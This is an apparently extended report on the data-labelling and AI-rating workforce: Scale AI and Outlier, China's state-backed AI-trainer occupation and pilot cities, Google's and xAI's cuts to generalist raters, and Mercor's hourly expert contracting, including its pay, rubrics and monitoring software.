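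Sama had taken weeks to wind down its work for OpenAI, while Remotasks only had to block access. A platform can cut off a country's workers overnight and open registration elsewhere, losing mainly the training and experience of the people it drops.

That freedom depends on the task, however. Outlier depends more on particular populations for its language and specialist projects, which may be why it has so many workers in expensive European countries even though it could recruit almost anywhere.

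### Spam on a Google project

Recruiting at this speed made it hard for Scale to know who was doing the work. Inc. magazine obtained internal documents about "Bulba Experts", a Scale programme that was supposed to use experts in relevant fields to train Google's AI systems. According to Futurism, contributors flooded the programme with "spam" between March 2023 and April 2024, the documents' term for gibberish, false information and text generated with ChatGPT. Raters well beyond Scale are also tempted to use ChatGPT in this way.

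Scale disputed Inc.'s account and said it had safeguards that removed spam before work went to customers. If so, Google may have received much cleaner data than the documents suggest. But filtering doesn't explain how so many unsuitable people got onto an expert project. Rapid growth was probably part of the reason, since the trouble began just as Scale's revenue was more than tripling. Payment by the task made things worse, because a worker who pastes in a chatbot's answer finishes sooner than one who thinks the task through, and loses money only if a reviewer notices.

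Documents about one customer's project support the criticism that Scale was selling expertise before it could reliably check for it. They can't support Casilli's much stronger claim, in *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, that Scale's expert programmes are something like a Ponzi scheme.

Scale also handled documents loosely. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that it left at least seven confidential Google manuals in public Google Docs, some describing weaknesses in Google's chatbot Bard, along with information about thousands of its own contractors. The habit presumably took hold because an open link is the easiest way to get instructions to a large workforce that changes every week.

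In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), the Vienna privacy group noyb announced five complaints to data protection authorities in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. It alleges that Outlier tracks workers with advertising tools and repeatedly checks their identity with biometrics. Scale calls the claims unfounded and says that contributors consent to its practices. No regulator has ruled yet. Some identity checking is hard to avoid on a platform where strangers rent accounts to each other, but account renting doesn't justify sending data about a rater's working day to TikTok or Facebook.

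### Meta's investment and the restructuring

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, in non-voting shares, and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead a research lab, according to *Meta Befriends Scale AI*. Other AI developers now had to decide whether to send their instructions and unreleased outputs to a company half-owned by a competitor. A vendor can learn a lot about a model's weaknesses from such material, as the Bard manuals had shown. Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, had planned to spend about $200 million with it that year and now intended to leave. OpenAI also wound down its work with Scale, but said it had started doing so before the deal.

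In July Scale laid off about 200 employees, 14% of its staff, and ended its work with 500 contractors. Jason Droege, the interim chief executive, told staff that the company had expanded its generative AI business too fast. Business Insider reported in September that Scale had also cut a team of generalist contractors in Dallas as it moved towards specialised projects. These figures probably understate the loss of work, because layoff counts leave out freelancers who stop receiving tasks.

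Sacra's *From Scale to Specialist Infrastructure* argues that the Remotasks model suits bulk labelling but is harder to defend when buyers want small groups of doctors or physicists and will pay only for difficult judgements. It considers this a deeper problem than the lost customers.

Scale has been looking for growth elsewhere. That September Droege was already describing a move into AI applications and services, with a focus on government, according to Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025). In May 2026 the US Department of War raised the ceiling of its agreement with Scale from $100 million to $500 million. In August Francis deSouza, formerly chief operating officer of Google Cloud, became chief executive. Scale AI (2026) says that both its data and applications businesses are gaining customers, including BP and the Mayo Clinic. The Next Web reports that applications are on track to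 overtake data within 18 months. That could happen even if the data business keeps growing, but Scale no longer expects to depend on the crowd it assembled.

### Nine hundred thousand accounts

Outlier claims on its website to have more than 900,000 experts, and noyb, a critic of Scale, repeats the figure, writing that the platform "employs" that many freelance workers. The number is best read as a count of accounts. Scale doesn't publish how many people work in a given week.

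Outlier also claims to have paid out more than $600 million. Divided among 900,000 accounts, that is about $670 each since 2023, or roughly what the European interviewees earned in half a month. Most accounts must have earned very little, and many perhaps nothing.

The same total allows a rough estimate of the active workforce. The table is based on three assumptions: Outlier paid the $600 million over three years, a full-time job is 2,000 hours a year, and an active worker puts in ten hours a week, slightly less than the Egyptian platform workers averaged.

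| Average pay, counting unpaid time | Total hours | Full-time equivalents | People active in an average week | Share of accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 an hour | 20 million | 3,300 | 13,000 | 1.5% |
| $15 an hour | 40 million | 6,700 | 27,000 | 3% |
| $5 an hour | 120 million | 20,000 | 80,000 | 9% |

The top row is probably too low, since few people seem to earn $30 for every hour they put in. The bottom row relies on two workers' estimates of their own pay. A reasonable guess is a few tens of thousands of people in an average week, though the number must have varied widely as projects started and ended. Rented accounts make the count even less certain, because one person can work under several names.

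The work may lead to something better for some of these people. *AI data annotators are a 'key enabler of AI growth'* (Combs, 2025) quotes a report that Oxford Economics compiled for Scale, in which many annotators called the role a "stepping stone". They were expressing a hope, which Scale benefits from, and Scale has not published how many of its generalists go on to expert projects.

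## China's plan to make data labelling a mass occupation

China's government has made data labelling an official occupation, with exams, college courses and cities that specialise in it, whereas Scale AI's generalists do similar work through accounts on a website, without a recognised trade. Officials count about 140,000 people labelling data in the first seven of those cities. That makes data labelling in China the best candidate so far for a mass occupation, although much of it involves roads, robots and medical images rather than judging a model's answers.

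### An occupation with five grades

In February 2020 China's labour ministry and other departments added "artificial intelligence trainer" and 15 other jobs to the national list of occupations, according to gov.cn. Listing an occupation gives colleges a basis for designing courses and lets approved bodies issue certificates, but it doesn't create jobs or set pay. The official classification counts AI trainers as service workers and AI engineers as professional and technical staff.

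The national standard has five grades, and grade 5 is the lowest. Grade 5 workers collect, clean and label data and carry out routine operations on AI systems. At grade 4 they also check data quality and review other people's labels. The job changes at grade 3, where trainers write the rules for processing data, test algorithms and improve how a system works in practice. Workers at grades 2 and 1 design AI products and train junior staff.

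Guangdong province's exam for basic data labelling and Shenzhen's 2026 contest for AI trainers test very different skills. The Guangdong exam is separate from the national grades. The provincial labour department's *Assessment Specification for AI Data Labelling* requires candidates to sort pictures of faces and cells, draw boxes around pedestrians and number plates, and trace the outlines of cars. Contestants in Shenzhen had to program in Python, train and tune a model that detects objects, and design AI agents, according to the organising committee's *Technical Document* (2026).

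In Shanghai, 16,300 people took AI-trainer tests in 2025 and nearly 11,000 received certificates, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI opens new employment windows* (2026). The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association (2026), one of the testing bodies, tests only for grades 5, 4 and 3 and accepts candidates from age 16. One training programme in Xuhui district had produced 5,193 certificate holders by October 2026, 4,957 of them at grade 3, according to the Shanghai labour bureau's *Significant Labour Shortage!* (2026). An employer can't use the grade to choose between applicants if 95% of them have the same one.

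The programme had sent just over 1,600 people to leading AI companies, less than a third of the number it had certified. Some of the others already had jobs, and some went elsewhere. The bureau cites graduates who used the certificate to get data-analysis jobs at chip companies. The number of certificates is therefore a poor guide to how many people label data or judge AI.

### Growth targets and subsidies

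The National Development and Reform Commission (2025), China's main economic planning body, and three other departments later issued the national policy on labelling, dated 26 December 2024 and published on 13 January 2025. Its central target is for the industry to grow by more than 20% a year up to 2027. The news site Huanqiu's *Industry to Grow More Than 20% a Year* put the industry's size in 2023 at about 80 billion yuan ($11 billion). At 20% annual growth, it would reach about 166 billion yuan in 2027.

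Much of the planned support would increase demand for labelling. Government departments can buy labelling services, and state-owned companies are to make more use of their own data, which must first be labelled. Labelling companies can also get tax breaks for research and local vouchers towards the cost of data, algorithms and computing power. The policy gives no total for this spending. It also encourages colleges to run labelling projects with companies, and training bodies to certify workers' skills.

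The policy sets no target for jobs, however, and it also supports tools that automate labelling. If output grew by 20% a year and output per worker by 15%, employment would grow by only about 4% a year. The American research centre CSET, which translated the policy, reads it as describing a high-tech industry for highly educated people rather than a cottage industry of poorly paid annotators.

Labour officials have shown a clearer ambition to employ large numbers of people. Yicai's *China Expands New Labor Brands Like AI Trainers to Boost Youth Employment* describes how the labour ministry has promoted AI trainer jobs as a source of work for young people. In October 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for measures to expand demand for AI trainers and certify their skills promptly, according to National Business Daily's *Speed Up New Occupations in AI* (2026).

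The labelling policy doesn't mention wages, working hours or insurance. The only rights and interests it promises to protect are those of labelling companies. These omissions are striking because the labour ministry helped to write the policy. General labour law still applies to anyone with an employment contract.

### 140,000 people and 119 petabytes

The government had already chosen seven cities as labelling bases: Chengdu, Shenyang, Hefei, Changsha, Haikou, Baoding and Datong. In August 2026 it announced 32 more, making 39, as Gao (2026) reported in *China to Launch Second Round of Data-Labelling Pilots in 32 Cities*.

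The latest employment figure covers only the first seven cities. They employed about 140,000 people in data annotation and had labelled more than 119 petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), according to Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026), published in July. Gao's *China Has Built More Than 100,000 High-Quality Datasets* (2025) put the total at just over 85 petabytes in December 2025 and reported that the cities had supplied data for 260 models.

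The headcount of 140,000 is several times a reasonable guess at the number of people active on Outlier in an average week, but only about one in 5,000 of China's workers. Officials don't say how many of the 140,000 work full time. If each new city came to employ as many people as the first seven do on average, the total would reach 780,000. That is probably too high, since the government presumably started with the places best suited to the work.

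Petabytes are an even worse measure of work. The total comes to about 850 gigabytes per worker. A preference comparison between two 500-word chatbot replies takes up about six kilobytes, so 850 gigabytes would hold roughly 140 million of them. At one a minute, these would take one person more than a thousand years, so nearly all the data must be images, video and sensor readings. Working hours could still be split quite differently between text and other data, because a few seconds of laser scans can take up more storage than everything a rater reads in a year.

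The industry's estimated size also doesn't match the headcount. *What Does an AI Trainer Actually Do?* (Han, 2026) cites a Chinese industry report that put average advertised pay for labellers and AI trainers at 6,479 yuan a month (about $900). At that rate, 140,000 people would earn about 11 billion yuan a year, compared with the 80 billion estimated for the whole industry in 2023. Labellers elsewhere, software, offices and profit would account for some of the difference, but the industry estimate probably also covers a good deal of data processing that involves little labelling by hand.

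### Work for Guizhou and Yunnan

Over a standard working month of 174 hours, the advertised average comes to about 37 yuan ($5) an hour. This is more than four times Sama's 2025 pay floor in Nairobi, although living costs differ. Beijing had the highest average, at 9,063 yuan a month. Pay in the poorer bases is probably well below these figures. Employers there often recruit through local colleges, so their jobs may never appear on a national recruitment site.

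Guizhou, a poor province in the south-west, had more than 10,000 labellers by December 2025, according to Huanqiu. A Shanghai vendor opened an office in the provincial capital in July 2025 and had 300 people there within about six months. Its work includes drawing boxes around cars, pedestrians and stone bollards in laser scans of roads, as Remotasks workers did in the Philippines. The local manager said the company came mainly for Guizhou's data industry, but also that labour was plentiful and reasonably priced. More than 53,000 people graduate in data-related subjects in the province each year. The company has partnerships with over ten colleges and planned to have more than 1,000 staff in 2026.

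These partnerships can give students a first job, but they can also supply companies with workers who are less free than ordinary employees to refuse the work or leave a bad employer. Rest of World reported in 2023 that vocational students were labelling data as interns for low pay, some of them because they needed the placement to graduate. It is unclear whether official headcounts include interns.

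The Shanghai labour bureau says the city's Xuhui district plans to send image labelling and other basic work to Yuanyang, a rural county in Yunnan province. Local people will take a short course, do the work and send the data back to Shanghai. The district has set up a training centre in Yuanyang, and Shanghai officials have run a labelling course at the county's vocational high school. The attraction for workers is a job close to home, but the bureau doesn't say what they will earn.

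Unlike Kenyan workers, Chinese workers can move to where the better jobs are. Over 1,000 of the 1,600 people whom the Xuhui programme placed came from central and western provinces. One was a chemical engineering graduate from the prefecture that includes Yuanyang, who had failed to find work in the chemical industry. After about a month's training, she joined a Shanghai company, where she cleans and classifies chemistry data for 13,000 yuan a month, twice the national average for advertised jobs. Her case may not be typical, since labour bureaus publicise their successes and she already had a degree. People from the same area without a degree are more likely to get the work that Shanghai sends out.

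### Chemists, robot teachers and former call-centre staff

The chemist's pay fits a trend that officials and academics have described since the policy appeared. Meng Qingguo of Tsinghua University told Huanqiu that labelling was gradually becoming knowledge-intensive and needed people with backgrounds in finance, transport, energy and medicine. In October 2026 the National Data Administration, the agency in charge of the pilot cities, listed industry-specific expert labelling networks among its tools for improving datasets, according to TMTPost's *National Data Administration Holds Meeting on Data-Labelling Pilots*.

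Job adverts show that pay for the same job title can vary widely. Han found that Huawei was offering AI trainers in Hangzhou 20,000 to 40,000 yuan a month, three to six times the national average. Recruitment for labellers and AI trainers grew by 30.3% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. Because that figure combines the two groups, it doesn't show whether employers are moving towards specialists, and neither does a single Huawei advert.

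Han also profiles Lu Zongyue, a mathematics graduate who works as an AI trainer for a Hangzhou company whose software identifies diseased bone marrow cells. Doctors at partner hospitals label the samples. Lu removes errors and inconsistencies, trains the model and tests it on new data. The company gets scarce medical judgement without hiring doctors as labellers, and a count of AI trainers would miss these doctors because they already have another job.

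There is also plenty of new demand for work that requires no degree. Beijing's *Third List of High-Quality Datasets Wanted* (2026) begins with data for robots and simulations of the physical world, including first-person video of hands handling objects, recordings from robot grippers and films of people at work in shops and hotels. One entry requires labels to be 99% accurate. In Shanghai, the robot maker AgiBot employs people to guide humanoid robots through wiping tables and packing popcorn, according to Xinhua's *AI reshaping how people work, create, collaborate* (2026). These jobs take patience and good coordination, and there could be many of them even if AI took over simple image labelling.

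Demand thus seems to be growing for both expert and basic work. A move towards experts would imply a narrow elite only if basic work were shrinking, and there is little sign of that yet. The market looks more like a split one, in which the better-paid work tends to stay in the richest cities.

### How much of this is oversight

The official totals don't separate labelling from judging model outputs, but what is known about the work points mainly to labelling. TMTPost's *32 Cities to Begin New Labelling Pilots* (2026) lists manufacturing, health care, transport and robots among the priority fields for the 39 cities. A worker who draws a box around a pedestrian in an image is telling a model what the image shows, but never sees what the model does with it, so this work is oversight only in a very loose sense.

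The clearest case of oversight is in customer service. Science and Technology Daily's *How to Catch AI's "New Rice Bowls"* (2026) describes an employee of the online retailer JD.com who became an AI trainer after nearly ten years of answering customers. He now looks for faults in the chatbot's replies, works out their cause and updates its information or settings. JD.com says it has helped thousands of people into upgraded roles over two years, but doesn't say how many of them check AI. These employees use knowledge from their old jobs and still work for the same employer, so they may not appear in any count of the labelling industry.

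If only a tenth of the 140,000 judged model outputs, that would be 14,000 people, a substantial workforce but too small to be a mass occupation. The actual share could be higher or lower, and adding one question to the official count would establish it.

It is also unclear how many of the jobs exist because of the policy. Chinese carmakers and AI developers would have needed labels anyway, and some of the work in the base cities would otherwise have gone to other cities. The state can create more jobs by ordering datasets itself, and it can train people to fill them, but cities may produce data that nobody uses in order to meet their targets. Officials seem to be aware of this risk, because at the October meeting the National Data Administration told the 39 cities to find out which datasets companies need before making more, and to judge the results by how well they work in practice.

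## How Google and xAI cut their generalist raters

While China was planning more labelling cities, two American developers cut workers whose jobs were much closer to oversight. In August 2025 more than 200 contractors who judged answers from Google's AI products lost their jobs. A month later xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, dismissed about 500 of the tutors who trained its chatbot, Grok. Both cases look like early signs of a narrow elite market, though xAI's fits better because many of the Google raters had master's degrees or doctorates.

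### What Google's raters checked

Google has long relied on outside companies to supply the people who check its search results. Kirn Gill, who works for the vendor Telus, described the basic task in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the research and advocacy group TechEquity. Google runs the same search through two versions of its algorithm, and Gill ranks the two sets of results by how well they meet the user's needs.

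GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, supplied generalist raters for search and in 2023 added "super raters" for AI products, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*. The super raters edited, rewrote and tested answers from Gemini, Google's chatbot, and from AI Overviews, the summaries in search results. Ricardo Levario, one of the first 25, had worked in elementary schools for almost a decade. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that he graded and rewrote answers and drafted detailed instructions for training the models. By the summer of 2023 GlobalLogic was hiring up to 20 people a week, and it soon turned to staffing agencies for more.

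Raters had to work fast, and GlobalLogic still expected 97% accuracy. One agency contractor on Google projects told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that she checked facts all day, with five minutes for each task. A Telus worker described being paid for five minutes to check a YouTube video that could last three hours.

In late 2024, Google also made it harder for raters to avoid subjects they didn't know. Instead of encouraging them to skip answers that needed expertise they lacked, it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A contractor in Arkansas had to judge an answer that recommended ginkgo for tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder. The contractor considered the claim "completely false", but judging it properly requires knowledge of the medical evidence.

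### Degrees, agencies and pay

Generalists at GlobalLogic started at $16 an hour, while super raters got $20 or more for the same kind of work, according to Fraizer. Super raters' pay depended on who employed them. Those on GlobalLogic's own payroll earned $28 to $32 an hour, while those employed through other firms earned $18 to $22, according to Goreja's (2025) summary of a WIRED investigation. A super rater with a master's degree could therefore earn only $2 an hour more than a new generalist, and $10 less than a colleague with the same job.

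Other suppliers paid less. In 2023 contractors at Appen and Accenture reviewed answers from Bard, Gemini's predecessor, for as little as $14 an hour, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. Gill said Telus paid $12 to $14 in 2025.

A degree often led to higher pay but not to different work. One worker with a doctorate told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the company had wanted experts in particular areas of biology, but that everyone did the same work regardless of qualifications, except on one task. The Christian Science Monitor reported that a former Gemini worker with a doctorate compared the job to marking a paper that a high-school student had plagiarised from the internet. These super raters had expert credentials but mostly did generalist work, which made them easier to replace than their degrees would suggest.

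### A union campaign and two rounds of layoffs

GlobalLogic's workforce on the Google contract began shrinking well before August, falling from about 1,800 raters in January 2025 to 1,400 by May after hundreds of layoffs. A union campaign was under way in the same months. On 21 January, Levario and other union members sent colleagues a survey about pay and conditions through the company's social channels. Two weeks later GlobalLogic banned the use of those channels during working hours. A manager told raters they could still chat about films, food and pets, but that pay wasn't really "work-appropriate".

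Levario complained to Hitachi. GlobalLogic's head of human resources replied at 8:59 on a Monday morning, and by one o'clock Levario had lost his job. The union took the case to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the right to organise. It alleged that the company had illegally restricted talk about pay and fired a worker for starting such conversations, according to *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025). Union membership tripled after the firing. GlobalLogic then dismissed two more workers. One had given other members a recording of his disciplinary meeting, and the other had warned colleagues that taking on management duties could affect their right to join the union.

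GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer. Google said the raters were "employees of Hitachi, not Alphabet" (Google's parent company) and that Hitachi was responsible for their conditions. In January the labour board had decided that another group of contractors worked for Google as well as for its supplier. That would have required Google to negotiate with them, but a court threw out the decision in April. Raters at each supplier will therefore probably have to bargain separately, and Google can still end its contract with any supplier whose workers win.

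The August layoffs came by email. Andrew Lauzon, a super rater, asked why and was told only that there was a "ramp-down on the project", according to HR Grapevine (2025). Some workers believed the company was punishing them for protesting about pay. Others feared their ratings were training an automatic replacement, and WIRED had seen internal documents about automating the work. A contractor in Texas gave a similar account to AWU-CWA and TechEquity: "We've rated AI tasks that were literally about rating AI tasks." But it was unclear whether Google's automatic rater was good enough to replace people, according to Tom's Hardware.

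News coverage of these raters largely stops in autumn 2025. If GlobalLogic hired nobody after May and all 200 people laid off in August worked for it, about 1,200 would have remained. This is a rough guess, because the number of Google's contractors isn't public. Shannon Wait, a union organiser, estimated that as many as 12,000 people at seven to ten suppliers worked on Google's AI. The August layoffs would be less than 2% of that number, few enough that the other suppliers could take on the work without outsiders noticing.

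### xAI's tenfold promise

xAI employed its tutors itself, so its cuts are easier to trace. They worked in the company's largest team, which had about 1,500 people before September 2025. The dismissal email called the change a "strategic pivot" and said that xAI no longer needed most of its generalist tutors, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*. They lost access to company systems immediately, with pay until their contracts ended or until 30 November.

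About 1,000 people remained. xAI had added roughly 700 tutors after February, so the cut probably reversed most of that year's growth but left the team larger than in the winter. The company also said it would "immediately surge" its specialist team tenfold, hiring in fields such as medicine and finance. Entrepreneur puts specialist pay at $45 to $100 an hour.

xAI did recruit. In early 2026 it sought accountants, scientists and even comedians, and Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026) describes adverts for traders and specialists in distressed debt. But there were more layoffs in March, and in June the company paused specialist hiring, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026).

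xAI probably didn't achieve the tenfold increase. Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) describes an internal note that put the number of experts on the team in the "hundreds". xAI gave no starting number in its announcement, but even if the team had reached 900 experts, a tenfold increase would mean it started with only 90. That seems too few, since about 1,000 tutors remained after a cut aimed at generalists.

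xAI seems to have had enough willing specialists. *Elon Musk’s xAI Reportedly Pauses Hiring For Grok ‘AI Tutors’* (Bhowmik, 2026) reports that the human resources department had more applicants than it could process and that insiders expected the hiring pause to be temporary. Management was also unstable. Around the time of the September cuts, a student on leave from university replaced a team manager who had spent more than a decade at Tesla's data annotation operation, according to Futurism. In June 2026 an engineer from Starlink, the satellite-internet service, replaced the student. The slow growth may therefore reflect how xAI was run more than how many specialists a developer needs.

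### What US data workers earn

The survey behind *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* provides the best available figures on the wider American workforce. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 people between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They tested the questionnaire on union members, then posted it on social media and circulated it through workers' networks. Respondents named 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize.

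Median pay was $15 an hour among the 137 people whose wages the researchers could use. The median respondent was paid for 29 hours a week, so someone with the median wage and hours would earn $22,620 a year. Two-thirds of respondents also spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. A worker with the median wage and hours who also waits three unpaid hours a week averages $13.59 an hour, and one who waits eight averages $11.76.

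| Employment status | Share of respondents | Median hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Part-time employee | 45% | $14.60 |
| Full-time employee | 36% | $21.00 |
| Independent contractor | 19% | $20.50 |

Contractors earn about the same hourly rate as full-time employees, but more of their time is unpaid. More than half were not paid for training, compared with a tenth of full-time employees, and contractors have no legal right to overtime pay or a minimum wage.

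The sample isn't representative. People with grievances are more likely to answer a union's survey, and TechEquity and AWU-CWA told respondents on the form for their *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* that the results would support organisations "working to build worker power". Some of the groups are also very small (the contractors' median is based on 21 people), and the report gives the contractors' share as 23% in one place and 19% in another. The $15 figure is still plausible for generalists at Google's suppliers, since it falls between the pay Gill describes at Telus and GlobalLogic's starting rate, but it is a poor guide to what specialists earn.

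Thirty-six percent of respondents thought they were training AI to replace their own jobs. Respondents are in a good position to know what tasks they do, but they can't see whether a developer later uses their work to replace them.

### Did AI replace them?

It is reasonable to suspect that Google cut raters because it was automating their work. The company was developing an automatic rater, its contractors were judging AI-written ratings, and comparing two ordinary answers is among the easiest rating tasks to give to a model. But this doesn't show that the automatic rater was doing the work of the people who left in August. Companies often cut staff because they expect a tool to be ready sooner than it is.

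Lower costs could also explain the cuts. Google could choose among several suppliers, some cheaper than GlobalLogic, and they competed hard. One agency worker recalled the head of Google's rating projects telling staff to speed up because "we don't have this project yet". The work could also have gone abroad. A US rater on $15 an hour earns more than 12 times Sama's 2025 pay floor in Nairobi, and many comparisons need only good English. But there is no direct evidence that another supplier took over the work, at home or abroad.

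Retaliation may have influenced whom GlobalLogic dismissed, especially in Levario's case. It explains the hundreds of layoffs less well, though the company could have used a real fall in demand to get rid of organisers. The labour board's staff could investigate such claims, but the board couldn't decide cases for much of 2025 because it lacked a quorum.

xAI most likely cut generalists because it wanted different feedback, although it may have felt able to drop them partly because AI could do some of their work. Simple cost-cutting doesn't fit well, because the company was replacing cheaper workers with more expensive ones. Its recruitment of bankers also coincided with an effort to win financial customers. xAI may still have been working to a fixed budget. Entrepreneur had earlier reported tutor pay of up to $65 an hour. At that rate, the wages of 500 tutors would pay for 325 specialists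 at $100 an hour, or about 720 at $45, working the same hours each. Those figures are roughly in line with the "hundreds" that xAI had by June.

The best evidence of whether AI replaced the raters would be monthly counts of rated answers, broken down by task and by who or what rated them. Suppose GlobalLogic's raters judged 100,000 Gemini answers in July 2025 and 60,000 in October. If Google's automatic rater scored the other 40,000, AI replaced people. If raters at Accenture or in another country scored them, Google changed suppliers. If nobody did, Google wanted fewer ratings, perhaps to save money. Equivalent evidence for xAI would show whether it gave the generalists' tasks to a model, an outside vendor or the new specialists.

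Google's own tests would also help, by showing whether its automatic rater agreed with experienced raters before August about as often as they agreed with each other. If it did, replacement would have been feasible. To test the claim of retaliation, the labour board could compare the share of union members among those laid off with the share among colleagues on the same projects who kept their jobs.

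## Mercor and the hiring of professionals by the hour

Developers that want bankers or doctors can go to Mercor, a San Francisco data vendor that hires professionals by the hour, instead of recruiting them directly, as xAI tried to do. Three 19-year-olds founded Mercor in 2023 to match overseas engineers with technology companies, and used an AI interviewer to screen the engineers. AI developers kept asking for people who could produce training data, so Mercor turned to supplying them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have been customers, and in October 2025 investors valued the company at $10 billion.

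Mercor publishes detailed rules for its contractors. The fullest account of working under them is Josh Dzieza's March 2026 investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine, based on interviews with more than 30 data workers. Some worked for other vendors, and most asked for pseudonyms for fear of retaliation. People with complaints may have been more willing to talk, but Mercor's rules confirm several of the conditions they describe.

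### From the AI interview to the first paid hour

One of these workers, Katya, was a freelance journalist before moving into content marketing, where AI took over much of the work. A recruiter's LinkedIn advert for copywriting from $45 an hour led her to Mercor's website, where an AI interviewer named Melvin questioned her on camera about her résumé.

Mercor says most interviews last about 20 minutes and are the only way it screens candidates. Software transcribes and evaluates the answers, and candidates can retake an interview up to three times. An extra interview costs the company very little, so it has no reason to interview only as many people as it needs. Mercor also pays referral bonuses of several hundred dollars. Katya applied for dozens of jobs and got three, which Dzieza found was not unusual.

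Successful candidates sign an offer letter, a contractor agreement and a confidentiality agreement that also covers inventions. Mercor's *Project Onboarding* adds a background check, which usually takes one to two weeks, and an identity check with a government document and a selfie video. Since July 2026 Mercor has also blocked anyone who signs in through a service that hides their location. These checks make it harder to rent out an account, as some Outlier workers did.

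Contractors then join a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, where a project lead posts instructions and announces new tasks. Each contract has a weekly limit on hours, and Mercor doesn't pay for unapproved hours above it. If a project pauses, the limit drops to zero. When a project ends, contractors have to apply for another, and Mercor never converts a contract into a permanent job.

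Most contracts pay by the hour, and the hours count only if contractors record them in Insightful, a program that takes a few screenshots an hour and monitors activity on the computer. According to Mercor's *Time Tracking & Pay Policies*, a person reviews suspicious hours before the company withholds any pay, and contractors can dispute the decision once. Contractors shouldn't expect to stay on a project if the reviewer has to cut their hours. Chris, a television producer, told Dzieza that Insightful prompted him to say whether he was working if he stopped typing for a few minutes. This test suits professionals poorly, since a lawyer reading a long judgment may type nothing for half an hour.

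Hourly contracts do protect contractors in one way, because Mercor pays for honest work even when the result is poor. Under the other arrangement in Mercor's *Contracts*, which is common for rubrics, contractors get a fixed sum for a set of items only after Mercor has approved all of them, so someone who finishes four out of five gets nothing.

Mercor's *Project Offboarding* lists missed deadlines, poor work and breaches of policy as grounds for removal. A project lead may first offer a struggling contractor a trial period with clear targets. But Chris said colleagues would mention on Slack that they had exceeded the time limit on a tricky task, and the next day they were gone.

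### Rubrics, stumpers and imaginary companies

Hundreds of people on Katya's first project wrote prompts, ideal answers and rubrics. Each task took several hours and then went to other workers for review. On some projects, one person writes a rubric, a second grades it and a third writes the ideal answer, known as a "golden output".

Other workers write a "reasoning trace", which explains every step towards the golden output as if a chatbot were thinking aloud. Models can learn from these traces how to approach similar problems. For a question about a company's value, the trace might explain why the analyst excluded a one-off property sale from profits before comparing the company with its rivals.

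When developers want only tasks that their models can't yet do, Mercor asks for "stumpers", questions that make the model fail. A stumper needs a definite right answer and a rubric that captures it, because otherwise no one could tell whether the model was wrong or the question was unfair. Finding the weak spots is the hard part, since models can pass physics exams yet recommend changing trains between lines that don't meet.

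In the most elaborate tasks, workers create an imaginary company. Mercor puts lawyers, bankers, consultants or teachers into teams and gives them email accounts, calendars and a chat app. They play colleagues on a business project, such as a mining company deciding whether to build data centres, and produce a hundred or more documents. One worker described several 16-hour days of this. A second team then looks for tasks that a model fails when working with these documents, and writes the rubrics and golden outputs. The result is a training environment with much of the clutter of a real office.

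Some of the work needs much less expertise. For her second project, Katya judged conversations between a chatbot and people who seemed to be its users, many of them apparently practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam. She scored how well the replies followed instructions and whether their tone was suitable, much as Google's generalist raters did.

### Rates from $16 to $150 an hour, and sometimes more

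Fortune (2026) reported in January that Mercor's adverts offered between $10 and $150 an hour and that the company put its average pay at $86. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, had claimed an average of $95 the previous September, compared with about $30 at Scale and Surge. The highest advertised rates have since risen. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes recruiters offering $400 to civil rights attorneys, though these adverts may not have been Mercor's. AITraining.jobs' *Geophysics Expert*, a Mercor listing, offers a more ordinary specialist rate for designing and reviewing tests that use real mineral-exploration data.

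| Work | Hourly rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights attorney, vendor unclear | $400 | PYMNTS |
| Geophysicist designing tests | $80 to $90 | AITraining.jobs |
| Copywriter | From $45 | Dzieza |
| Tagging short videos, before November 2025 | $21 | Dzieza |
| Tagging short videos, after the change | $16 | Dzieza |

Contractors earn the advertised rate only when they have work. A contractor paid $85 an hour who gets ten hours a week for half the year earns about $22,000, slightly less than an American rater with the median wage and hours in the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity.

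### Pauses, shorter limits and unpaid time

Katya's first project paused two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. She had been counting on the money for a deposit on a flat. The next offer arrived at 6.30 on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes before an introductory call. On that project, managers announced new tasks half an hour ahead, and people stopped whatever they were doing to claim them before they ran out.

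Her third project was almost the same as the first, except that she also had to defeat the model, in the same time and for $8 an hour less. Nearly every worker Dzieza interviewed described similar increases in demands, shorter time limits and lower pay. For a retail expert writing stumpers, the time limit for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half.

Under Mercor's rules, a contractor's rate is fixed throughout a project. That is compatible with Katya's experience, because each project comes with a new contract and the company can offer less for the next one. Mercor can also switch a project from hourly pay to pay by the task. It says such a switch isn't a pay cut, but the switch does transfer the cost of slow or difficult tasks to the contractor.

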